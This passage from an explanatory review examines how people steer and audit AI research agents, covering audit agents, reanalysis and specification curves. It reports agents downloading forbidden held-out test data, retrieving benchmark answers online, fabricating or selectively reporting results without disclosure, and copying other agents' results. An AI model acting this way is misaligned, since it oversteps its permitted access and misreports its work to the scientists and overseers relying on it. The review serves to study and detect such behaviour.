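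Participants were also not significantly better at detecting when the agent had drifted from their intent (p = 0.055). Two found the agent too fast to follow, and one of them preferred to wait and review everything at the end. *Reconstructing Trajectories as Storylines* suggests adjustable speed or pauses between steps.

### Correcting the definition at step 3 or step 12

Suppose that each of the 12 steps in the customer analysis takes ten minutes and that steps 4 to 12 all use the definition from step 3. Redoing step 3 alone takes ten minutes, while redoing steps 3 to 12 takes 100 minutes. The table applies each design to this hypothetical case, treating MUSE's stages as steps.

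| Interface | What could reveal the error | Correction at step 3 | Correction after step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | The code or a strange result | No planned pause | Write a new prompt; about 100 minutes |
| Stepwise | An assumption shown before the code runs | Edit one line; no rerun | Edit the line; 100 minutes, and later edits disappear |
| Phasewise | An assumption or plan shown before any code runs | Edit before running; no rerun | Regenerate the whole analysis; 120 minutes |
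| AdaLens | The plan's wording, or an account-status column where purchase dates should be | Pause, modify and relaunch the plan; 10 minutes | Create new plans for the affected findings; up to 100 minutes |
| MUSE | A stage summary or a warning about an unchecked column | Revise the step; 10 minutes plus any later work already begun | Revise the step; 100 minutes, and the agent replaces old files |
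| Intermediate artifact | The definition, the number of active customers and a few examples | Correct the definition; 10 minutes | Correct the definition; 100 minutes |
| NarraSteer | A filter for open accounts, if the agent used one | Change the filter; 10 minutes | Drag a new path with the right filter; up to 100 minutes |

AdaLens has no action that recalculates finished findings, so after step 12 the analyst would have to work out which ones used the wrong definition. MUSE handles this better because it redoes everything downstream.

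An agent may not need to redo all its later work after a correction. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent trained to accept messages during a run and decide which finished work remains valid. If three of the nine later steps only counted orders by region, the agent could keep them and finish the correction in 70 minutes. If it wrongly kept a fourth step that used the old definition of an active customer, the report would contain two definitions.

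The analyst's time is probably worth more than the agent's. At three minutes per step, reading all 12 steps in Stepwise takes 36 minutes even if nothing is wrong, while reading one well-chosen artifact takes three. The artifact's contents also matter. A busy manager might approve "customers with an open account" because it sounds reasonable, but would be more likely to object to a total of 38,000 active customers if last month's report listed 22,000.

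### Which errors need a person

An analyst does not need to correct every error an agent makes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and went back. Duan and colleagues recommend intervening mainly when an agent is unlikely to resolve an error alone.

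An agent will probably miss a wrong definition, because it causes no crash or error message. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the agents in the MUSE study rarely made syntax errors but often produced complete-looking results with questionable assumptions. An analyst with limited time should therefore leave crashes to the agent and check definitions, exclusions and the choice of outcome.

The agent may also fail to carry out a correction. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that in nearly all the software repair failures it examined, the advice was correct but the agent did not manage to follow it. After changing the definition of an active customer, the analyst should check that the new total is close to 22,000 before letting the agent continue.

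### Measuring whether intervention helps

Most of these studies measured how people felt about an interface or how quickly they worked with it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly eight people could look up information in the records of long-running agents. They answered questions 38% faster with its interface than with an existing dashboard, but the paper leaves experiments on live human steering for future work.

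None of the studies compared how useful the finished analyses were to people who needed the answers. In the 2024 comparison and the MUSE study, the researchers supplied the questions. NarraSteer's users chose their own focus, but the datasets were given to them. The two analysts in the AdaLens case studies brought their own data and questions, but there was no second system to compare AdaLens with.

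Sivaraman and colleagues explain that correctness is hard to quantify in open-ended problems. They suggest that more edits to an artifact could mean it supports reasoning well, but a worse agent would also need more edits. Researchers could get a clearer measure by planting a wrong definition at a known step of a run lasting several hours, then counting how many people who know the data notice it, and how many steps later.

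## Auditing finished analyses

Many analysts see an agent's work only after the run has ended. For their accuracy check, Mitchener and colleagues drew 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, about as many reports as one run produces. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check a claim against the notebook or paper behind it, 100 claims take 25 hours, about twice as long as the longest Kosmos run. Claims about data may take longer, since an average run executes 42,000 lines of code.

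Checking a random sample is faster but leaves most of the errors in place. About a fifth of the statements in the accuracy check were wrong. At that rate, a reviewer who spends five hours checking 20 of 100 claims at random will find about four errors and miss about 16. This gives a rough error rate, but the five hours are better spent on the claims that the main conclusion depends on. If there are five of these, each with an 80% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is only about a 33% chance that all five are right.

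Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for the Google study *AI in Science*. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output, and estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. A 25-hour review of one Kosmos run would use up more than three weeks of those savings.

It is less clear how much checking scientists do now. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more expertise. But a follow-up could be a request for clarification or revision rather than a check, and the messages don't record checks scientists made elsewhere.

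### Four checks, quickest first

A reviewer can save much of the 25 hours by rejecting irrelevant claims before verifying anything. The table lists the checks in one possible order, each with a made-up example, based on the hip data, of a claim that fails it.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does anyone in the field have a reason to ask this? | Patients who had surgery after 1 March are taller |
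| Support | Does the trace contain the evidence for the claim? | The report says early standing shortens the stay by a day, but the notebook says 0.4 days |
| Reproduction | Does a fresh analysis give the same answer? | The program counted transfers to another ward as discharges |
| Null comparison | Does the result beat arbitrary alternatives? | Eating lunch on the day of surgery goes with an equally short stay |

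If judging relevance takes one minute per claim and 20 of 100 claims pass, the first two checks together take less than seven hours. A person should do the first check, because Evans found that automated evaluators agree only weakly with scientists about which ideas are worth adopting. The other three checks are easier to delegate.

With this order, a reviewer may skip a dull claim that supports an important one, such as a statement that early and late standers were equally ill. The reviewer should skip a dull claim only if no relevant conclusion depends on it.

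### What a finished report leaves out

A report can read well and still omit the decisions that produced its results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that write machine-learning papers. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented for the study. Both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning this in the paper. They also tended to report the experiments that scored best on the test data, even when their earlier validation results were weak.

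Luo and colleagues then built an LLM auditor to detect such faults. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it read only the finished papers, and 74% of the time when it also read the logs and code. The researchers therefore recommend that journals require the logs and code for any research an AI system has done autonomously.

Negative results are especially easy to omit. Evans also analyzed 39 million papers and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the drop, but the drop gives reviewers a reason to search the trace for null results missing from the report.

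### Finding corrupted claims in a trace

In DiscoveryAgent, where a scientist picks a hypothesis between rounds, reviewers can use an audit agent, a separate LLM agent that searches the trace to check claims and answer questions. DiscoveryAgent saves its full working state and a readable summary after every request, and labels each version of the code by round and request. One kind of audit agent can only read these files. Another can also run new analyses, which it saves in a separate folder so that reviewers don't confuse them with the original work.

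Queen and colleagues tested read-only auditing on reports about classifying variable stars, which change in brightness. They took 50 claims from each of three final reports, written by DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent that worked in a loop. They corrupted 25 of each 50, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. They repeated this five times for each report, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor had to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as detecting an error.

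The best auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, reached an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims when it could read the trace, which means about two missed errors or false alarms per 50 claims. Without the trace, its F1 fell to 0.268. Flagging nine of the 50 claims at random would have scored about the same, and flagging all 50 would have scored 0.67. The auditor therefore probably flagged few claims, which is reasonable when it has no evidence to check them against.

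Auditors did less well with the other two traces, even though these usually contained the necessary evidence. In the Kosmos trace, a dataset summary pointed to another file for the share of stars measured in one colour band. Only three of six auditors noticed that the share in the report had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. The correct value of another figure appeared in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and four of nine auditors missed it.

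The coding agent kept its logs, code and results in one unstructured folder. All three auditors missed that the agent's report no longer included a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was spread across several experiments. In another case, summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model, and two of nine audits failed to recover the right figures. Auditors therefore need to be able to tell which number belongs to which claim, even when everything has been stored.

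Half the claims in the experiment were wrong. Real reports are unlikely to have the same error rate, and this affects how useful the flags are. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. In the experiment, 96% of its flags would be correct. In a report with five wrong claims out of 100, it would flag about five wrong claims and four sound ones, so nearly half its flags would be false alarms.

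The more important limit is that every planted error made the report disagree with the trace. When DiscoveryAgent grouped genes by the first letters of their names, the report and trace could agree and both be wrong. An irrelevant question also causes no disagreement between them. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how well auditors find errors in traces, not whether the science is correct.

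### Eight reviewers and one corrupted paper

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They generated a paper from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent run on protein mutations, had LLMs propose ways to misrepresent the results, and removed those that seemed too easy or almost impossible to find. This left 36 errors in the paper. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review it. All of them had the paper and the code, and four also had the trace and an audit agent.

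| Average per person | Paper and code | With trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The group without the audit agent found one planted error in total. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. Even if everyone in one group had outperformed everyone in the other, randomly dividing eight people would produce that result about 3% of the time.

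The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the audit agent. Queen and colleagues barred the paper-and-code group from using any AI tools, although most programmers would now use a coding assistant for this job. A fairer test would add a third group with an ordinary coding agent and the same files. Without that group, readers cannot tell whether the advantage comes from DiscoveryAgent's organized trace or from having an LLM to search the code.

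Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors. Reviewers using the agent also reported 19 problems that matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults in the original work and others false alarms, but the scoring did not distinguish them. In one session, the agent claimed that two numbers were inconsistent. After the reviewer pointed to a figure, the agent identified that the numbers measured different things and withdrew the claim.

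### The downloaded test data

In the same protein run, an audit agent found a serious fault that nobody had planted. The researchers had held back some of the measurements to test the finished model and had told the analysis agent not to obtain them. The audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the held-out data and identified the round in which it happened.

Access to the answers would tend to raise an agent's score, so a reviewer who looked only at performance would have no reason to be suspicious. Like DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos obtained answers it was not supposed to have. Queen and colleagues excluded it from the protein comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

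The team restored DiscoveryAgent's saved state from the end of round 5 and reran the work from round 6. Deleting the downloaded file would not have been enough, because later findings and code could still have depended on it. Before restarting, they blocked the web addresses of known sources of the test data and tightened the agent's access to files. Further audits found no more downloads in the later rounds or in the run that a scientist had steered.

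The audit fixed the problem, but only after the agent had used part of its budget on work the team had to discard. Even with known addresses blocked, the agent might find the same data elsewhere online. Cutting off network access during model development would be safer, but an agent that needs to read papers or fetch public data can't work without it.

### Repeating the analysis

An analysis can match its report and still depend on a file that no longer exists or a step that nobody recorded. Rerunning the code will reveal this. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built this check into an autonomous research system. A reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the original agent revises the paper. All five final runs produced papers whose results could be recomputed.

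However, rerunning the same program repeats its mistakes. If the program counts a transfer to another ward as a discharge, every rerun will give the same wrong length of stay. A reviewer who writes a new analysis from the raw data is more likely to notice the mistake. Mitchener and colleagues' evaluators worked this way when they checked Kosmos's claims without seeing its code.

Queen and colleagues used audit agents for this kind of reanalysis in the immune-cell study that identified relay genes. In the original run, the odds that a relay gene was linked to autoimmune disease were 2.91 times those of other genes. With a fixed list of disease genes, the figure was 2.44, so the finding held but was somewhat weaker.

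The reanalysis changed a second claim more. Using several definitions of a drug target, DiscoveryAgent had reported that relay genes are unusually often potential targets. The reanalysis used a single definition and adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had already described each gene, because much-studied genes tend to have more known links to drugs, whatever their role in the cell. DiscoveryAgent had not considered this explanation in its original run. After the adjustment, only the association with small-molecule drugs remained.

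### Comparing a result with random genes

A result can reproduce exactly and still be unremarkable if arbitrary alternatives do just as well. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked for this in three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public radiation biology data. They rebuilt each analysis, then replaced Kosmos's genes with randomly chosen ones thousands of times. The random results form a null distribution, and the share of them at least as strong as the original result is an empirical p-value.

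Kosmos hypothesized that p53, a protein that switches on other genes when radiation damages DNA, responds more strongly in cells with more active DNA-repair genes. It also hypothesized that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation predicts how breast cancer cells respond. Its last hypothesis was that a gene signature, a score averaged over 12 genes, predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment.

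| Predictor | Data | Result | Random choices at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| 12-gene signature, by concordance | 248 patients | 0.613 | 1.66% |
| 12-gene signature, by hazard ratio | 248 patients | 2.46 | 37.4% |

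Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a success, the p53 hypothesis as a failure and the 12-gene signature as ambiguous.

Four cell lines were too few to test the hypothesis, although Nusrat and Nusrat describe it as refuted. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time, so this dataset could not have confirmed the hypothesis at the usual 5% level. A reviewer could have rejected Kosmos's claim on sample size alone.

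The signature shows why an ordinary p-value can mislead. The rate of recurrence was 2.46 times as high for each one-point increase in its score (the hazard ratio), and a standard test gave p = 0.007. Yet more than a third of random 12-gene signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1. Many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so a random set often predicts recurrence to some extent.

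The signature did better on concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of recurrence the score predicts correctly. Its concordance was 0.613, which only 1.66% of random signatures reached. Guessing would give 0.5. The two measures may disagree partly because of units. Each score is a plain average of gene activity, and a score that varies little between patients can have a large hazard ratio per point without predicting much. Concordance doesn't depend on the score's units, so it is probably the fairer comparison.

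CDO1 is the strongest result, but 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in these same 16 cell lines, a good ranking was almost guaranteed. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge reusing Kosmos's datasets and recommend further research on the gene. A correlation in new cell lines would be much better evidence.

The right null distribution depends on the claim. Shuffling the hip patients' lengths of stay would test whether early standing has any relationship with recovery, and with 80,000 patients almost any relationship would pass that test. A more demanding test compares early standing with other things patients did on the day of surgery, such as eating lunch or walking to the bathroom. If all of these are associated with equally short stays, early standing may only be a sign that a patient already feels well. Queen and colleagues made a similar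 comparison for relay genes and found no significant link to heart or eye disease, which suggests that the link to immune disease is specific.

### What scientists want to check themselves

In November 2026, Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports findings from interviews with 17 US scientists. Their concerns were about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured idea.

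Ai2 concludes that checking the final answer is not enough. Researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. They could answer at least the last two questions by auditing a complete trace, as happened with the downloaded test data. Omitted sources are harder to identify, because a trace records what the agent retrieved and may contain no sign of a paper it never found.

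The scientists disagreed about what to delegate. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Learning such skills matters for auditing because a scientist who has never done an analysis by hand is less likely to notice when an agent does it badly.

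Some participants welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but were uneasy about using AI to review other people's unpublished work, because of concerns about confidentiality and fairness. An outside reviewer who uploads a hospital's trace to an audit agent could create the same confidentiality problem, since the trace may contain patient data.

Ai2 presents the interviews as exploratory, and the 17 participants came from its existing network, so they can't represent scientists in general. Ai2 has proposed, but not yet developed, tests of whether agents overlook contradictory evidence or open files without permission. The five headings don't explicitly cover whether a question was worth asking, although the biologist who chose not to use AI to generate ideas evidently cared about that.

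### Relying too much on an AI reviewer

An audit agent saves time only if the reviewer accepts some of its verdicts without repeating the work, and people tend to accept too many. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by deleting a sound finding that the audit agent called misrepresented. The reviewer who checked the figure avoided this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. This is harder to avoid because nothing prompts the reviewer to look.

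The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Checking an audit agent's verdict against thousands of lines of code takes far more work than changing a label, so reviewers may be even less likely to correct a wrong verdict.

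Evidence from peer review suggests that AI assistance may also make reviewers more lenient. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a 2026 survey, discusses an estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for a 2024 machine-learning conference were written with AI help. It also reports that papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one, and borderline papers 4.9 points more likely. The study inferred AI use from the text, so some reviews may be misclassified. A larger analysis, of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, found that reviews that appeared to be AI-written were more lenient toward weaker papers.

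*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLM assistance reduced peer reviewers' workload without significantly improving the quality of their reviews. The results may not fully apply to audits of agent analyses, because peer reviewers usually judge a finished paper, while an audit agent can point to evidence in the trace.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's opinion can reduce over-reliance. A surgeon could first mark the ten most important claims as convincing or doubtful, then open the audit and look into every disagreement. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An audit agent should therefore give the exact file and line behind each verdict, so the surgeon or a statistician can check it in a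 minute.

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes researchers who came to trust AI tools gradually, by checking the tools' logic, and only for lower-stakes tasks. An audit agent could likewise match numbers to notebooks while a person judges the methods and the question. Even a careful reviewer of one trace sees only the analysis the agent chose to run. An audit could approve one report that finds early standing shortens hospital stays, and another that finds no difference after a different but defensible adjustment for illness.

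## Testing how far a result depends on the agent's choice of methods

A single agent could write both of those reports. If it tries both adjustments for illness and reports only the one that gives a clear effect, someone auditing the report will find a sound method, working code and matching numbers. The agent's trace should contain the other adjustment, but checking the trace won't help if someone ran the agent ten times and kept only one.

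Statisticians call this situation a garden of forking paths. Each fork is a choice with more than one defensible option, such as which illnesses to adjust for, and each path is a specification. Choosing a path to report based on its result is selective reporting, even if it isn't deliberate.

### How often a search succeeds by chance

Suppose early standing has no effect on how long hip patients stay in hospital, and an agent tests it in 20 ways. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

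1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Specifications of one question are rarely independent, because they use mostly the same patients and variables. Their false positives tend to occur together, so a search is less likely to find at least one than if the specifications were independent. The table assumes normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 in 20 tests |
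|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 5% |

An agent can compensate for the correlation by trying more specifications. In Miao and colleagues' experiment on agents with opposing beliefs, one run fitted 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

The calculation also assumes that every test is unbiased. If sicker patients stand later, a specification that ignores earlier illness will almost always produce a significant difference with 80,000 patients, so a search that includes that specification will nearly always turn one up.

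### Same data, different analysts

Human researchers also disagree when they analyze the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) covers 100 published claims, each reanalyzed by at least five researchers. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of those that could be compared falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

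A language model can give different answers when it repeats the same task. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested 48 combinations of model, prompting method and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They ran each combination ten times on records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed people and whether that rate depended on the number of appointments.

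Identical runs gave different estimates, even at a temperature of zero. Most of the differences began in data preparation. For example, how a program ordered the records could change which one counted as a person's first appointment. The estimated slopes varied in size and direction, although most runs found no significant relationship. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so agents that can check intermediate results may vary less.

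Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used agents that could run code and revise it. They gave each agent a hypothesis, a fixed estimand and one of three datasets. They fixed the estimand because analysts who measure different things may only appear to disagree. The datasets came from the soccer study, a trial of AI help for programmers, and US election surveys.

The researchers combined four models with five prompts, for a total of 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read each full transcript and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It passed 3,303 runs (67%), but their results still differed. The estimates ranged from negative to positive on whether people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. The analysts had chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining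 survey years.

### Beliefs and instructions in the prompt

Bertran and colleagues' five prompts ranged from expressing scepticism about the hypothesis to telling the agent to maximize the evidence for it without saying so in the report. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming one. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most insistent prompt and 23% with the neutral one. These rejections reduced the gap but did not close it.

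Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analyst models. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26% to 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor from another company would have been a better check.

Telling the agents that the hypothesis was probably true or false had only a modest effect. Miao and colleagues found that belief had a stronger effect. They assigned 20 agents to each side of four questions. The questions were about immigration and support for welfare; coffee and health; social media and teenagers' mental health; and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and reported one. Reviewers found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and these 137 leaned toward the assigned beliefs on all four questions.

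The researchers measured how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents were 2.0 percentage points apart, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years. Shuffling removed any real relationship from the data, so the agents' choices must have produced this remaining gap.

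One such choice was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, and those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent would use new arrivals were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. Agents also interpreted the same result differently. When two of them found a small negative relationship in a simple model, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Across all the agents' specifications, that control made a positive result less likely, so a motivated choice does not always favor the result the agent wants.

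Belief may have mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment than in the other because they required a long search and told the agents to recall their perspective before every round. Their prompts also told agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible. An exploring agent that rereads an analyst's expectations in its brief for hours is in a similar position, so the brief should leave out the expected answer.

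An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the same immigration question.

In the 2026 paper, prompting Claude Code to select supporting results raised the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimated effects stayed essentially the same. A reviewer should therefore compare the estimates as well as the conclusions.

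### Peer review and imitation

If agents disagree because some choose worse methods, criticism should bring them closer together. Gao and Xiao tested this in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), using 150 Claude Code agents and ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated yearly trends for six hypotheses about the market. For four of these hypotheses, the table shows the spread of the middle half of the estimates and the single choice that best explained the differences.

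| Hypothesis about | Spread (percentage points a year) | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Effect of trades on the price | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be right if the share price rose by about 11% a year. The hypothesis did not specify whether volume meant dollars or shares.

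Two AI reviewers then criticized each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Next, the agents read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, but mostly because they imitated those reports. For the volume hypothesis, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They would have switched in one direction if they had worked out which measure was better.

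Agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore weak evidence. An analyst who wants independent answers also has to keep the agents' files apart, because agents in trial runs without isolation found and copied each other's results.

### Turning the spread into a test

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times and considering the whole distribution of results. Gao and Xiao found that repeated runs mostly rediscover the same forks, so their own method has one agent list the options and another judge them. An analyst can combine the two approaches in five steps:

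1. Log every specification the agents try, and add any defensible ones they missed.
2. Write down rules for excluding indefensible specifications, and apply them before seeing any results.
3. Run the rest and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. This plot is called a specification curve.
4. For each fork, compare the results under its different options.
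5. Report the whole distribution and the choices that change the conclusion.

One example is the claim that hip patients who stand on the day of surgery go home at least half a day sooner. The 60 specifications for testing it use three sets of adjustment variables, which might be age and sex; age, sex and earlier illness; and all of these plus pain on the day after surgery. Early standing may affect that pain, so adjusting for it could hide part of the benefit. A rule against adjusting for anything measured after the patient stood excludes the 20 specifications that adjust for pain and leaves 40.

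Suppose all 40 specifications find shorter stays. The 20 that do not adjust for earlier illness give differences of 0.6 to 1.1 days, so they all support the claim. The 20 that adjust for it give 0.1 to 0.6 days, and only four reach half a day. The claim holds in 24 of 40 specifications (60%), but the rate is 100% without the adjustment and 20% with it. This shows the surgeon that the answer depends on whether early standers were healthier to begin with. The team has a good argument for trusting only the adjusted results, but it made that argument after seeing the estimates, so the report should still show both groups.

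In a table this large, a threshold of half a day is a better test than a p-value. Gao and Xiao instead examined ten papers from a management journal and counted a specification as supporting a published claim if its result had the same direction and a p-value below 0.05. For the main results, the share of specifications that met both criteria ranged from zero in two papers to 78% in one, although in nine of the ten papers most specifications agreed with the published direction. In one paper, 95% agreed on the direction but only 3% were significant. The treatment in that paper applied to whole areas, but the original calculation had treated smaller units within them as separate evidence.

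The agents reproduced all ten papers' original estimates, so repeating the published analyses would not have revealed these problems. Five papers gave an assurance about a particular choice, but their own data did not support that assurance. The researchers did not pick all the papers at random, so these figures do not show how common fragile results are.

### How unusual the reported result is

Miao and colleagues propose a single number for how far a reported result lies from the rest of the distribution. They call it the m-value:

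m = 2 × min(share of specifications at or below the result, share at or above it).

If an agent reported the 1.1-day difference and that was the largest of the 40, the m-value would be 2 × 1/40 = 0.05. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how much a result could vary with different patients and the same method, an m-value reflects how much it could vary if the same patients were analyzed with different methods.

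The researchers calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, which they compared with 4,392 agent specifications of the immigration question. If the human analyses were random draws from the distribution of agent specifications, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent tried, so some may look extreme because the agents' search was too narrow. The m-value also depends on the prompts. Two thirds of the agent runs in the comparison began with a strong opinion about immigration, and different opinions could have produced a different distribution.

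### Choices missing from the list

A multiverse analysis can only vary the choices that somebody has listed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reexamined the soccer analyses that one model had produced for Bertran and colleagues, who had sorted the choices using a fixed list of 21 categories. A third of the 1,120 choices fit none of those categories.

ForkSCOPE builds its list from the finished analyses. A language model separates the decisions in each program from the other lines, links the decisions to sentences in the report, and groups those that do the same thing. To find forks, it checks whether a competent analyst could make two decisions in the same program. Dropping patients with no discharge date and estimating their missing dates are options at one fork, because no analyst can do both. Adjusting for age belongs to a different fork, because an analyst can drop those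 patients and also adjust for age.

From 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, the system extracted 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 options at 317 forks. Many forks matter little because almost everyone makes the same choice. Balaji and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of options,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of analyses that took one option. A 90–10 split gives 1.2 and a 60–40 split gives 1.9. They call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and this number exceeds 1.5. Only 17 forks qualified, so a person could realistically review them all.

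Sixty percent of the decision points that analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the earlier researchers' shorter, curated list. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, although this rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

The choice most closely related to an analysis's verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. A model based on 36 such choices explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts among analyses that were not used to fit it. The agents did not make these choices at random, so the relationship between choices and verdicts may not be causal.

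The map is not fully stable. Repeated runs on the same input found between 281 and 317 forks, although two independent builds agreed on all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. Human raters also noticed that some forks combined separate questions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. Balaji and colleagues have tested ForkSCOPE on only one research question and not yet studied how people use it.

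### Who decides which specifications count

Deciding which specifications to exclude can change the result as much as any other choice in the analysis. Gao and Xiao's validation agent checks whether an option estimates the quantity in the claim, suits the study's design and differs from the other options. Of 1,857 options across the ten papers, it rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 (about a third) questionable.

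A model from another company repeated the whole procedure. The two models agreed on 74% of the options for statistical estimation but only 60% of the options for what to measure and whom to study. Their overall verdicts matched on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four papers, the claim held in none of the specifications under one model's preferred significance test but in 38% under the other's.

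Experts also disagree when they judge an agent's analysis. Miao and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 agent analyses. In 78% of the analyses, a majority of the reviewers found no major error, but agreement between reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reviewers saw summaries instead of code, and another agent had already repaired some faults. The 78% figure therefore measures how often the methods looked defensible after repair, which is a lower standard than being correct.

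A statistician should decide whether to adjust for pain after surgery. A surgeon should decide whether "early" means the day of surgery or the first six hours, and whether days in hospital are the outcome that matters. The surgeon should choose before seeing the estimates. ForkSCOPE's viewer supports this by showing which forks affect the results but hiding the direction in which each option moves them.

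### What a wide spread means

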